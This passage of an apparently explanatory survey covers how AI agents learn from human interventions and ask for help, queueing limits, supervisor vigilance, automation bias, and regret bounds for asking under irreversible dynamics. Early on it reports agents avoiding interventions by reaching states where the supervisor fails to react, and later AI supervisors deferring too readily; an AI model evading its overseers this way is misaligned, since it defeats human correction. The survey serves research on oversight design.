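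The supervisor no longer has to act well, only to intervene at the right times. Luo and colleagues report that RLIF did two to three times as well as the best DAgger variant on average, and its lead was larger when the simulated expert was worse. Timing is essential because random interventions would penalize good and bad actions alike. Asking at random did help in CoinRun, because the agent received the expert's action when it asked.

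With this kind of reward, the agent can also avoid interventions without acting well, by getting into states where the supervisor fails to react, as the Road Runner agent illustrates. If the supervisor intervenes only against harmful actions, the agent also has no reason to do anything useful, since a robot that stands still is never penalized.

In HIL-SERL, presented in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a person watches a robot arm learn and takes over to correct it, and the robot still receives a reward for completing the task. Lin, Deng and colleagues explain in *UniIntervene++* (2026) that HIL-SERL stores the corrections twice, once with the robot's general experience and once with the original demonstrations, and trains on a mixture of the two stores. The corrections therefore have more influence on the policy than their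 number alone would give them, but the robot can still improve on them if a different behavior earns more reward.

*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) uses no task reward. Whenever a person takes over, the method assigns +1 to the person's action and −1 to the action the robot would have taken. It spreads these values to earlier steps and also trains the policy to copy the person. Each robot learned from 2,000 steps at five steps per second, or about seven minutes of supervision, and training took 15 minutes in all. This is far less than the months that Saunders and colleagues calculated, although the robots had to learn a task rather than rule out every catastrophe.

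A wheeled delivery robot trained in this way avoided people walking around it in a corridor in 90% of 20 trials, compared with 45% for behavioral cloning with the same amount of human data. A four-legged robot learned to follow a person. When the person made a sharp turn, which never occurred in training, the robot kept up in all 20 trials, while the cloned policy failed in all 20. During training the robot had sometimes lost sight of the person through its own mistakes, and the supervisor had shown it how to recover. The cloned policy's training data included few such moments. The paper doesn't report how often people intervened with the real robots.

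### Automating the takeover

HIL-SERL needs a person to watch throughout training and decide when to step in. In October 2026, Lin and colleagues gave most of this job to a second learning agent, the scheduler, which chooses which of three controllers runs a robot arm for the next stretch of time. The first is the policy in training. The second steers the arm back toward a recorded successful run. The third, CodePolicy, is a program that builds a plan for the task out of simple movements. A person can still override any of them for safety.

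The scheduler receives the task reward minus a penalty for each call to a helper and a penalty for the length of each turn, much as a designer can penalize an agent for queries. With this reward alone, the scheduler might keep relying on a dependable helper and never detect that the policy had improved. The system therefore periodically runs the policy without help and checks its progress along the recorded path. These periods get longer after several passes in a row and shorter after safety failures or large deviations from the path.

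The researchers compared this system with HIL-SERL and two partly automated methods, AutoSERL and UniIntervene, on five tasks: transferring a ring, inserting a tube, inserting a USB plug, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel. AutoSERL derives its corrections from a single demonstration. Before training on the task begins, UniIntervene, the predecessor, learns when and how to recover, and it doesn't change afterwards. Success rates come from 60 trials per task after training, and the middle column gives the share of training steps under human control.

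| Method | Human control | Success |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 54.03% | 83.67% |
| AutoSERL | 14.29% | 73.67% |
| UniIntervene | 18.84% | 83.67% |
| UniIntervene++ | 0.77% | 89.67% |

The fall in human control is much too large to be chance. The gain in success is less certain, since six percentage points amount to 18 more successes in 300 trials. The robot also needed no less help, since human or automated helpers controlled it for 56.04% of training steps with UniIntervene++, slightly more than humans did with HIL-SERL. Software had taken over nearly all of that work, but someone had to write the software for each task.

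When the researchers removed the CodePolicy software, success fell to zero on both tasks they tried, ring transfer and towel folding. The learned timing mattered less. Replacing the scheduler's choices with random ones at fixed probabilities lowered success from 88.33% to 75% on the ring task and from 85% to 80% on the towel task. As in CoinRun, much of the benefit came from having a competent helper, and only part from calling the helper at the right moment.

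Automated helpers can also fail in situations that their designers did not foresee. In one ring transfer with AutoSERL, the gripper closed without grasping the ring. AutoSERL returned the arm to the recorded path, and the arm completed the motion without the ring. CodePolicy could handle this failure because it included instructions to reopen the gripper and try again. The experiments did not test the trained robots after deployment in a new kind of situation, for which neither helper might have a suitable response. The human override would matter most in that case, but it requires someone to still be watching the robot.

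### Fewer requests, but new errors

An agent that learns from corrections needs less help over time. If it meets the same difficulty 200 times and 20 corrections are enough to teach it, it needs help 20 times instead of 200. The robot experiments show this decline. In the last round of HG-DAgger training, Kelly and colleagues collected fewer than the planned 2,000 labels because the driver no longer had enough reason to take over from the policy. On the ring task, the UniIntervene++ policy's share of control rose from 35.78% to 90.51%, and its success rate without help rose from zero to 88.33%.

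Requests for help don't automatically decline as the robot improves. ThriftyDAgger's thresholds are percentiles of the robot's own scores, so if the designer recalculates the thresholds, even a much better robot will ask at roughly the budgeted rate. Hoque and colleagues suggest a smaller budget in deployment than in training. Fewer takeovers can mean that the supervisor has become less attentive, so the designer should also check how well the policy does without help, as Lin and colleagues did.

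Unlike one-off answers, learning from corrections updates the agent, and every update can change what it does in states where it used to act well. The Pong agent kept returning to an error it had already learned to avoid, and the Road Runner agent found a new error after 16 million frames. An update can also make the trigger unreliable, because a threshold that suited the old policy's scores may be too high or too low for the new policy's.

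A designer can limit these problems by collecting corrections during deployment but updating the policy only at intervals. Before deploying each new version, the designer can test it on the situations that led to earlier corrections and on ordinary ones that the old version handled well, then reset the trigger's threshold. The agent takes longer to benefit from corrections this way, so the supervisor has to answer some of the same questions again between updates.

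## How much supervision people can supply

People can answer only a limited number of an agent's questions per hour, take time to respond and sometimes answer wrongly. The CoinRun and YRC-Bench experiments provide little evidence about these limits because their supervisors were programs.

### A queue of robots

Suppose one supervisor looks after 20 robots, each robot asks once an hour on average, and an answer takes 2 minutes on average. The supervisor is busy for 40 minutes of every hour, which sounds comfortable. But the questions arrive at random times and some take much longer than others, so a line can form even though there is time to spare. The standard formula for the mean wait before an answer begins is

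W = s · ρ / (1 − ρ)

where s is the mean time per answer and ρ is the share of the supervisor's time that answers take up. With 20 robots, ρ is 2/3 and W is 4 minutes. With 28 robots, ρ is 28/30 and W is 28 minutes, so 40% more robots make the wait seven times as long. At 30 robots the supervisor has no slack at all, and the formula gives an infinite wait.

The formula assumes that questions arrive independently at a steady average rate and that answer times follow an exponential distribution, with many short answers and a few long ones. A robot that stops while it waits can't ask anything new, so the real wait in a small fleet would be somewhat shorter. Under the same assumptions, the chance of waiting longer than a time t is ρ · e^(−(1−ρ)t/s). About 13% of questions would wait more than ten minutes with 20 robots, and about 67% with 28.

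Robots wait less for help when supervisors share a queue, because no supervisor is idle while a robot is waiting. If two supervisors jointly look after 40 robots, the mean wait is 1.6 minutes, compared with 4 minutes if each looks after a separate group of 20.

The number of questions also depends on how reliably an agent is less confident when it is wrong. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) evaluated 16 AI agent systems on 750 audits of patient records. Two of the systems were almost equally accurate without human review, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach 76% with review, the first needed a person to check 39.2% of cases and the second 29.6%. At 2 minutes per check, 1,000 cases would take about 13 hours of a person's time with the first system and 10 with the second.

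### When every robot meets the same novelty

The queue formula fails when a change in conditions affects the whole fleet, because the robots' questions are no longer independent. If all 20 robots ask at the same moment, the last one waits for 19 answers, or 38 minutes, and the average wait is 19 minutes. If the change persists and each robot has a new question 5 minutes after its last answer, the supervisor never catches up, and each robot gets one answer every 40 minutes. A day like this would barely change the year's average query rate, so a designer who plans staffing from that average would miss the problem.

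In December 2025, a power outage hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's robotaxis sent requests for confirmation faster than people could answer them. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to congestion in some places. According to Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025), cars stopped where they were or pulled over with hazard lights on, and observers reported blocked intersections. Waymo suspended the service until Sunday evening.

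The confirmation rule dated from Waymo's early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. Waymo did not say how many requests the cars made or how long they waited, so outsiders cannot compare the event with a queue model. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis also blocked others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard if remote assistance handles each car separately.

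### How long a takeover takes

After the wait in the queue, the supervisor still needs time to take control. Most measurements of this delay come from automated driving, where the car hands over to the person in the driver's seat. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in simulators. Across 520 mean times, drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to brake, steer or press a button after a request or a critical event. The means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, but the longest came from a test with a 60-second countdown, so it probably reflects the time available more than drivers' reaction speed. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds, and drivers were one second faster the second time they took over.

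A driver may brake before regaining full control of the car. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* recorded 540 takeovers, in which drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to react and another 3.89 seconds to regain control. A car at 100 km/h travels about 195 meters in those 7 seconds. The slowest driver took 21.2 seconds to regain control after reacting.

Designers also have to allow for drivers who are much slower than average. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found that the 7 seconds commonly allowed for drivers to take over is often too short. Recommendations in the literature ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. But a very early warning can do harm, because the driver may take it for a false alarm.

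In practice, the request may come too late. When *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real cars at the limits of their automation, both issued takeover requests only about half a second before leaving the lane. A remote supervisor with other requests waiting could not respond in that time. A moving vehicle that can't stop safely therefore needs someone who is already watching.

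### Attention during a long watch

People who watch for rare events tend to miss more of them as time passes, an effect called the vigilance decrement. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) calls it one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, although researchers still disagree about its cause. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that the effect typically appears within 20 to 35 minutes and that half of the decline comes in the first 15.

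Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) describes a car simulator test of how well people supervise automation. Sixty licensed drivers watched the road for 40 minutes while the car drove itself, looking for dangerously stopped vehicles that the automation could not detect. Their accuracy was at best about 88% in the first ten minutes, and it then fell by between 7 and 21 percent. Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018) reports that an earlier study by Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton found a larger decline, with drivers detecting 30% fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning.

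How much people's accuracy declines over time depends on the task. In *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks*, participants had to withhold a response to certain signals. Their accuracy fell from 0.59 to 0.50 over four blocks of a demanding version of the task but stayed at about 0.65 in an easier one.

People are worse at detecting rare events. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, describes an experiment that varied the share of targets from 2% to 36%. People caught more of the targets when targets were common, though they also raised more false alarms. As an agent improves and its errors become rarer, a supervisor may therefore become less likely to catch each one. The estimate of 330 working days for a person watching a competent Pong agent did not account for this.

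### Agreeing with a wrong proposal

A supervisor may answer a question badly, especially if the agent has proposed a bad answer, because people tend to rely too much on a machine's output. This tendency is called automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. A meta-analysis cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that wrong advice from clinical software made a wrong judgment 26% more likely. If that is a relative increase, it would raise a 20% error rate to about 25%.

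Some experiments have found far larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
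|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The study simulated the AI system, and its run of perfect advice followed by 30% errors is unlikely in ordinary use. In a radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants judged each image before receiving AI feedback. Correct feedback then raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, while wrong feedback lowered it by only 4.8, or 9.6 among students.

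The effect may also be weaker among people doing their real jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four used experts working on familiar kinds of task, while many of the nine recruited online workers who had little reason to check the advice. Expertise does not fully prevent the bias, though, as the mammogram figures show, and neither does training in AI. In a randomized trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors could choose to consult a language model. According to AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, doctors averaged 73.3% accuracy when the model's advice contained errors in three of six cases, compared with 84.9% when it was error-free.

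A designer can't rely on supervisors' reported trust in the agent to detect when they accept its incorrect recommendations. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study of mostly nurses, found that participants reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them.

### Too few questions and too many

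An agent that rarely asks for help leaves its supervisor out of practice and unaware of what it has been doing. Drivers showed a small version of this effect when they needed an extra second for their first takeover. A remote operator who last heard from a robot three days ago may need several minutes to work out where it is and what it was trying to do.

If an agent asks constantly and nearly all its proposals are right, the supervisor can approve them unread and will rarely see any harm. Suppose 10% of the proposals are wrong, and a supervisor who inspects them properly makes the wrong decision 1% of the time. If the supervisor inspects only half and approves the rest unread, the error rate is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%. A designer should use that figure, not 1%, to decide whether a query is worth making. Approval prompts in software agents can also create the habit of approving without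 reading. Frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore the machine altogether, which *Trusting the Tool* calls disuse.

Response times are a rough check on whether the supervisor is inspecting the agent's questions. If a question needs two minutes of study and the approval arrives in two seconds, the supervisor probably didn't inspect the question.

### Supervisors who know or see less than the agent

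A state that is unfamiliar to the agent may also be unfamiliar to the supervisor. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, reports that experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow wrong advice. In an unfamiliar state, an expert may lose both advantages and behave more like the inexperienced radiologists. This suggests that supervisors may be most easily led in the states where agents ask for help, though that is an inference, since the radiologists were reading ordinary mammograms.

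The agent may also have sensors that the supervisor lacks, so the supervisor must decide how far to trust the agent's report. A confidence score could help, but people often struggle to use one. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, study how quickly a person could learn to use such a score in yes-or-no decisions. They call the person's confidence, h, and the machine's confidence, b, "aligned" if the true probability of a "yes" never falls when either rises. The best rule is then to say yes when b exceeds a threshold set for each level of h.

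Without alignment, the total shortfall from the best rule after T decisions can grow at least as fast as √(|H|·|B|·T), where |H| and |B| are the numbers of confidence levels the person and machine use. With perfect alignment, a learner can keep the shortfall to about √(|H|·T·log T), which doesn't depend on how many levels the machine uses. These results assume that the person learns the right answer after every decision, so a supervisor who sees a strange state once and never finds out how it turned out can't calibrate trust this way.

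### An AI system as the supervisor

A stronger AI system could remove much of the queue because several copies could answer at once. There is no obvious reason for their attention to fade after half an hour. The system could also be available for every decision, which no human team could do.

An AI supervisor would not help with states that are unfamiliar to both it and the agent. The CoinRun expert could help because it had trained with the coin in random places. A more skillful agent trained only on the original levels would probably have run past the coin as well. If an agent errs in 5% of cases and the AI supervisor catches 90% of those errors, errors remain in 0.5% of cases. But if half of the errors come from a gap in training data that both share, and the supervisor catches none of those and 90% of the rest, errors remain in 2.75% of cases.

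AI supervisors may also defer too readily. *Trusting the Tool* draws on research on automation bias to test whether a language model that audits software for vulnerabilities relies too much on an analysis tool's assurances. It also tests remedies modeled on those for people, such as having the model commit to an answer first.

A designer could let the AI supervisor answer most questions and pass the rest to a person. If it passes on 20% of the questions from 28 robots, the person receives 5.6 an hour, and the mean wait drops from 28 minutes to about half a minute. But these would be the hardest questions, and if each takes 6 minutes to answer, the mean wait is 7.6 minutes. If conditions changed for the whole fleet, the AI supervisor might pass on nearly everything, and the person would face the original backlog. If its confidence stayed high despite the change, it could send the same wrong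 answer to every robot.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

**Batching.** A supervisor who handles similar questions together needs to understand the situation only once. If that takes one of the 2 minutes each question needs, five related questions take 6 minutes instead of 10. When a shift affects the whole fleet, one answer may serve every robot, but a wrong answer also reaches them all. As a similar remedy, Waymo began giving all its cars information about regional outages so that they could proceed more decisively. Direct tests of batching are harder to find than evidence that the breaks it allows are helpful. In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate review, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in attention.

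The form of the alert matters, since drivers responded about 1.4 seconds faster to a sound or vibration than to a visual signal alone, although Zhang and colleagues had few studies of this. Evidence on explanations is mixed. According to *Trusting the Tool*, they can increase over-reliance on a machine's answer, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. Asking people to decide before they see the recommendation also reduces over-reliance. A robot should therefore first send the camera image and its reason for asking, then show its proposed action only after the supervisor has chosen one.

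If a robot can wait safely, a slow answer delays the robot instead of causing an accident. The San Francisco outage shows that stopping is not always safe, because a stationary car can block an intersection. The designer also has to plan for the slowest answers. With 20 robots and a mean wait of 4 minutes, about one question in eight would go unanswered for more than ten minutes, so a robot that can wait safely for only ten minutes needs a further fallback, such as driving slowly to a parking space.

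A designer can audit supervisors by mixing in test proposals whose correct answers are already known. If 2 of 200 daily proposals are wrong, adding 20 wrong ones raises the share of errors from 1% to 10%, and the vigilance research suggests that people would then catch more of the errors. Giving supervisors feedback on their results should also help. In early laboratory studies, feedback reduced or eliminated the decline in attention, while urging people to concentrate had no effect. In flight simulations reviewed in *Check the box!*, participants showed less automation bias when they were responsible for overall performance and did better when instructed to verify the system, but adding a second crew member did not help.

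Audits also measure the supervisor's error rate, though only roughly. If a supervisor catches 17 of 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 62% to 97%. The planted errors must come from situations the designer already understands, so a supervisor who catches most of them may still miss errors in states nobody has seen.

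## What can be proved about agents that ask or abstain

Tests and audits cover only the unfamiliar states that someone thought to create. A mathematical guarantee can also cover others, if the world, the agent and the supervisor satisfy its assumptions.

### The "Heaven or Hell" problem

Suppose an agent has two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. The agent can't learn by trial and error, because it can't undo its first choice. If it picks the first action with probability 0.7, it ends up in Hell 30% of the time in worlds where that action is good and 70% of the time in worlds where it is bad. No choice of probability brings the higher of these two figures below 50%. With a reward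 of 1 per step in Heaven and 0 in Hell, the expected regret over T steps is therefore at least about T/2 in one of the two worlds.

Most of the theory avoids this problem by assumption. Some papers reset the agent after every episode, and others assume that it can get from any state to any other. Still others compare the agent only with the best it could still do from its current state. An agent in Hell performs perfectly by that standard, since all actions there are equally bad.

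*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows that even this forgiving standard requires risky experiments. An agent that eventually meets it in every environment with computable probabilities can never stop experimenting, because in one of those environments a plan that has failed a hundred times brings maximal reward forever on the next attempt. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1%. The paper proves that, if the true environment does not offer near-maximal reward forever, the agent will eventually either destroy itself or become incapacitated, meaning that it loses every recognizable opportunity to destroy itself.

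A cautious agent therefore needs information it didn't get by trying things. Designers can supply a safety rule or a safe policy in advance, or let the agent ask someone who knows.

### A model in which any mistake may be the last

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, set up a simple model of asking. At each of T steps the agent receives an input x and either picks an action y or queries the mentor, their name for the supervisor. The mentor follows a fixed policy π^m, which need not be optimal, and answers a query with its action for the current input. The payoff μ_t(x, y), between 0 and 1, is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step t if none has happened before. The agent's chance of getting through all T steps is the product of its payoffs, and its regret is

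R_T = ∏ μ_t(x_t, π^m(x_t)) − ∏ μ_t(x_t, y_t)

This is the extra chance of catastrophe from having the agent act instead of the mentor.

Ordinary guarantees require only that the average regret per step approach zero as the number of steps, T, grows. That is too weak when mistakes can be catastrophic. An agent with a 1/√T chance of catastrophe at each step would meet the requirement, but over 1,000,000 steps it would face a 0.001 chance of catastrophe a million times and almost certainly fail. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to approach zero. They also want the share of steps with a query to approach zero, so that the agent becomes self-sufficient.

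The agent never observes a payoff. In reality one sees whether a catastrophe happened, not how probable it was. All the agent's information comes from the mentor's answers, so it needs some way to apply an answer to inputs it has not asked about. The model provides one through an assumption called local generalization:

|μ_t(x, π^m(x)) − μ_t(x, π^m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

The left side compares, for input x, the mentor's choice with the action the mentor chose for another input x′. The right side is the distance between the inputs times a constant L. If L is 0.5 and the mentor braked in a scene 0.02 away, braking now is at most 0.01 less safe than what the mentor would do.

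Whether local generalization holds depends on how the inputs are encoded. In Plaut and colleagues' example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry similar risks. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, encoding the spots by size alone would violate the assumption. To satisfy it, the encoding would have to place the two spots far apart.

### Why a mentor and similarity are not enough

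Even with a mentor and local generalization, an agent that seldom asks is almost certain to fail in some environments. Plaut and colleagues prove this by constructing such environments. The inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the agent has two actions. They divide the interval into f equal sections and choose the correct action for each section independently, so an answer in one section gives no information about any other. The correct action is always safe. The wrong one is safe at the edges of a section but becomes riskier toward the middle, where the risk reaches L/(2f), the most that local generalization allows. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the correct action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization.

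With L = 1, a million steps and 10,000 sections, the wrong action has an average risk of 0.000025. An agent that asks 1,000 questions learns about at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest, so it acts wrongly on about 450,000 steps. The risks add up to 11.25, so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would have been certain to avoid it.

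The proof uses more sections than queries but fewer sections than steps. With as many sections as steps, each error would reduce the chance of survival so little that an agent that was always wrong would still survive with a probability of about e^(−L/4), which is 78% for L = 1. The proof shows that if the number of queries grows more slowly than T, the worst-case regret approaches 1, even if the agent knows L and every input in advance.

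A real mentor's policy is unlikely to switch between actions thousands of times without any pattern. The positive results therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the agent knows and is not too flexible. One measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the policies in a class can assign two actions in every possible combination. The rule "brake if the obstacle is closer than some distance" has a VC dimension of 1, because no version of it brakes for the farther of two obstacles but not the nearer one. In the construction with f sections, the VC dimension is f, which grows without limit.

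A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are "smooth", meaning that no region is more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be under a uniform distribution. If an adversary can choose each input exactly, the proof requires a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure for learning one example at a time. The braking rule has an infinite Littlestone dimension, because an adversary can keep choosing distances closer and closer to the unknown threshold. Plaut and colleagues show that some such classes are still learnable with adversarial inputs, but leave the general question open.

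### Asking when there is no similar precedent

Their algorithm combines Hedge, a standard method for learning which of many policies to follow, with a check for unfamiliar inputs. It works as follows, with ε a small number that the designer sets:

1. The agent replaces the class of possible mentor policies with a finite list that approximates it, and gives each listed policy a weight of 1.
2. At each step it queries the mentor with probability 1/√(εT), whatever the input. After such a query it reduces the weights of the policies that disagreed with the mentor, and lets one with the fewest errors on that input propose an action.
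3. If it made no query of this kind, it draws a policy at random in proportion to the weights, and that policy proposes an action.
4. The agent then searches its stored answers for the nearest input on which the mentor took the proposed action. If there is none within a distance of ε^(1/n), where n is the number of dimensions of the input, it queries the mentor, takes the mentor's action and stores the answer.
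5. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

Unlike an ordinary novelty detector, step 4 depends on the proposed action. Suppose a car's policy proposes to overtake, and the mentor has braked in three nearly identical scenes but has never overtaken in a similar one. A novelty detector would classify the scene as familiar, while this agent would ask the mentor for help.

Hedge keeps the number of mistakes, meaning unprompted actions that differ from the mentor's, to roughly Tε. The check in step 4 limits the loss from each mistake to L · ε^(1/n), because the mentor took the same action for some input within distance ε^(1/n). Multiplying these limits gives a regret of roughly L · T · ε^(1 + 1/n). A smaller ε makes the agent safer but requires more random queries and more stored answers to cover the same space.

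With ε = T^(−2n/(2n+1)), the regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of queries is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithms. Both meet the goal as T grows. The table gives the values for a million steps, with all constants set to 1.

| Dimensions n | Queries | Extra chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 251,000 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 966,000 | 0.93 |

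With ten dimensions, the query rate would fall to 10% only after 10^42 steps. A color image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers, and with n = 12,288 the formula allows a query on all but about 280 of the million steps. The theorem therefore gives no useful assurance that an agent working from raw images will ever stop asking.

These are upper limits, and an agent might ask much less if its inputs occupied only a small part of the space. A designer could also compress each image into a few features, but local generalization fails if the compression loses something that matters. In CoinRun, the agent's features apparently did not represent the coin. Two scenes, one with a coin and one without, could then have the same features but require different actions. The distance between them would be zero, and at that distance local generalization allows no difference in safety, however large L is.

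### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

The 2024 model evaluates the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of inputs, and survival is the only aim. In an MDP, the agent's actions affect which states come next, and it also has to earn reward. The 2024 paper left open whether an agent can do well in an MDP with irreversible actions, a single attempt and ever fewer queries. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues showed that an agent can, under similar assumptions. They define regret as the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, with each following its own path from the same start. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the regret is T − 1.

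The proof has three steps, called reductions because each turns a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one. An example shows how the steps combine, using one dimension, a million steps, L = 1 and a Littlestone dimension of 5.

The first reduction starts from a standard algorithm that learns the right answer after every step. In this example, that algorithm makes at most 5 mistakes on average. The new version queries on k of the T steps, chosen at random, and learns only from those. This can multiply the expected number of mistakes by T/k. With k = T^(3/4), or about 32,000 queries, the new version makes at most 158 mistakes on average.

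The second reduction adds the check for a similar precedent, with a distance limit of T^(−1/(n+1)), which is 0.001 here. Each mistake then adds at most 0.001 to the risk of catastrophe, so 158 mistakes add at most 0.158. Any algorithm that does well enough in the first setting can replace Hedge.

The third reduction shows that the same algorithm also earns reward. It requires local generalization for transitions, which means that if the agent borrows the mentor's action from a similar state, the probabilities of the next states change by at most L times the distance between the two states. The agent's path then stays statistically close to the mentor's. One mistake can still reduce the reward on every later step, so the limit on regret is about T times the total from the second reduction. In the example this is 158,000, out of a possible reward of 1,000,000.

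This last step works because the agent never observes payoffs, so its guarantee applies to every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. The proof can therefore use the chance of moving into any set of states as the "payoff", including the states where the mentor earns its reward. Safety alone would not guarantee a high reward, since a parked car is safe but does not earn one.

In general, both the regret and the number of queries are of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the dimension, ignoring logarithms and constants. For a million steps, that is about 32,000 queries with one dimension and 534,000 with ten. The dependence on dimension is still severe, and the authors describe the bounds as only barely sublinear when n is large. They also say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because approximating the policy class takes so much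 computation.

### Mentors for agents with a list of possible worlds

An agent with more prior knowledge can manage with far fewer questions. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the agent a finite list of hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis describes how the environment behaves and how the advisor (the supervisor) acts. The advisor must never enter a trap, a state that permanently reduces the achievable reward, and must take the best long-term action with more than some minimum probability.

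The agent keeps a probability for each hypothesis, updates it after every observation, and permanently drops hypotheses that become too improbable. It draws one hypothesis at random according to these probabilities and follows the best policy for it for a fixed number of steps. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe as long as the true hypothesis is among them, because the advisor never enters traps. If not, the agent lets the advisor choose the action for that step.

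Kosoy's version of "Heaven or Hell" has two actions, *a* and *b*. In one world, *a* earns a reward of 1 every time and *b* leads to a state with no reward ever again. In the other world, the roles are reversed. The advisor would take only *a* in the first world and only *b* in the second, so neither action passes the check and the agent delegates. If the advisor takes *a*, the agent can rule out the second world and act alone from then on, having asked only once.

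Kosoy measures the length of the task by the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Regret grows as the 3/4 power of the horizon, and the number of delegations grows as the 1/4 power. Ignoring constants, a horizon of a million steps would give a regret of about 32,000 units of reward and 32 delegations. But the constants depend heavily on the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, four actions and an advisor who takes the best action at least 10% of the time, the worst-case regret bound becomes informative only for horizons above about 6 × 10^13 steps, even if the remaining constants take their most favorable values.

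Kosoy's agent can also become better than its advisor, because an advisor who picks at random among safe actions meets the conditions if it picks the best action often enough. Plaut and colleagues' agents are guaranteed only to approach the mentor's performance. But their regret is defined for a mentor of any quality, while a human advisor with even a slight chance of entering a trap fails Kosoy's condition.

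Cohen and colleagues drop the finite list. Their agent, Mentee, starts with a probability for every computable environment and for each of a large set of possible mentor policies. It estimates how much its beliefs would change if the mentor took over for the next m steps, for many values of m, and is more likely to defer when the expected change is larger. Its starting beliefs have finite entropy, so it can gain only a finite amount of information, and its probability of deferring therefore approaches zero. The value of its policy eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

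In a test on a 10 × 10 grid, each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that deducted 30 points on every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher than the mentor and higher than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps.

Mentee's guarantee is limited. It sets no rate at which deferrals must decline, so they could take arbitrarily long to die out. It compares Mentee with how the mentor would do from Mentee's current position, so an agent already in Hell would satisfy it. Although exploration is as safe as the mentor, its designers acknowledge that Mentee can still destroy itself when it acts alone on a wrong belief. According to Plaut and colleagues, the reward guarantee for Cohen and Hutter's (2020) pessimistic mentor-guided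 agent also disregards any harm the agent has already done to its prospects.

### Abstaining without a mentor

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies what an agent can achieve when nobody is available to help. In each round, the agent receives an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or "commits", which means following a policy it learned earlier. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent observes a noisy reward when it commits and learns nothing when it abstains. This is a bandit problem, so the agent's actions don't affect later inputs.

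The origin of the input space represents a completely familiar input, for which committing is worthwhile. An input's distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is. The reward for committing can change by at most L per unit of distance, so it can fall as inputs become less familiar, but not abruptly.

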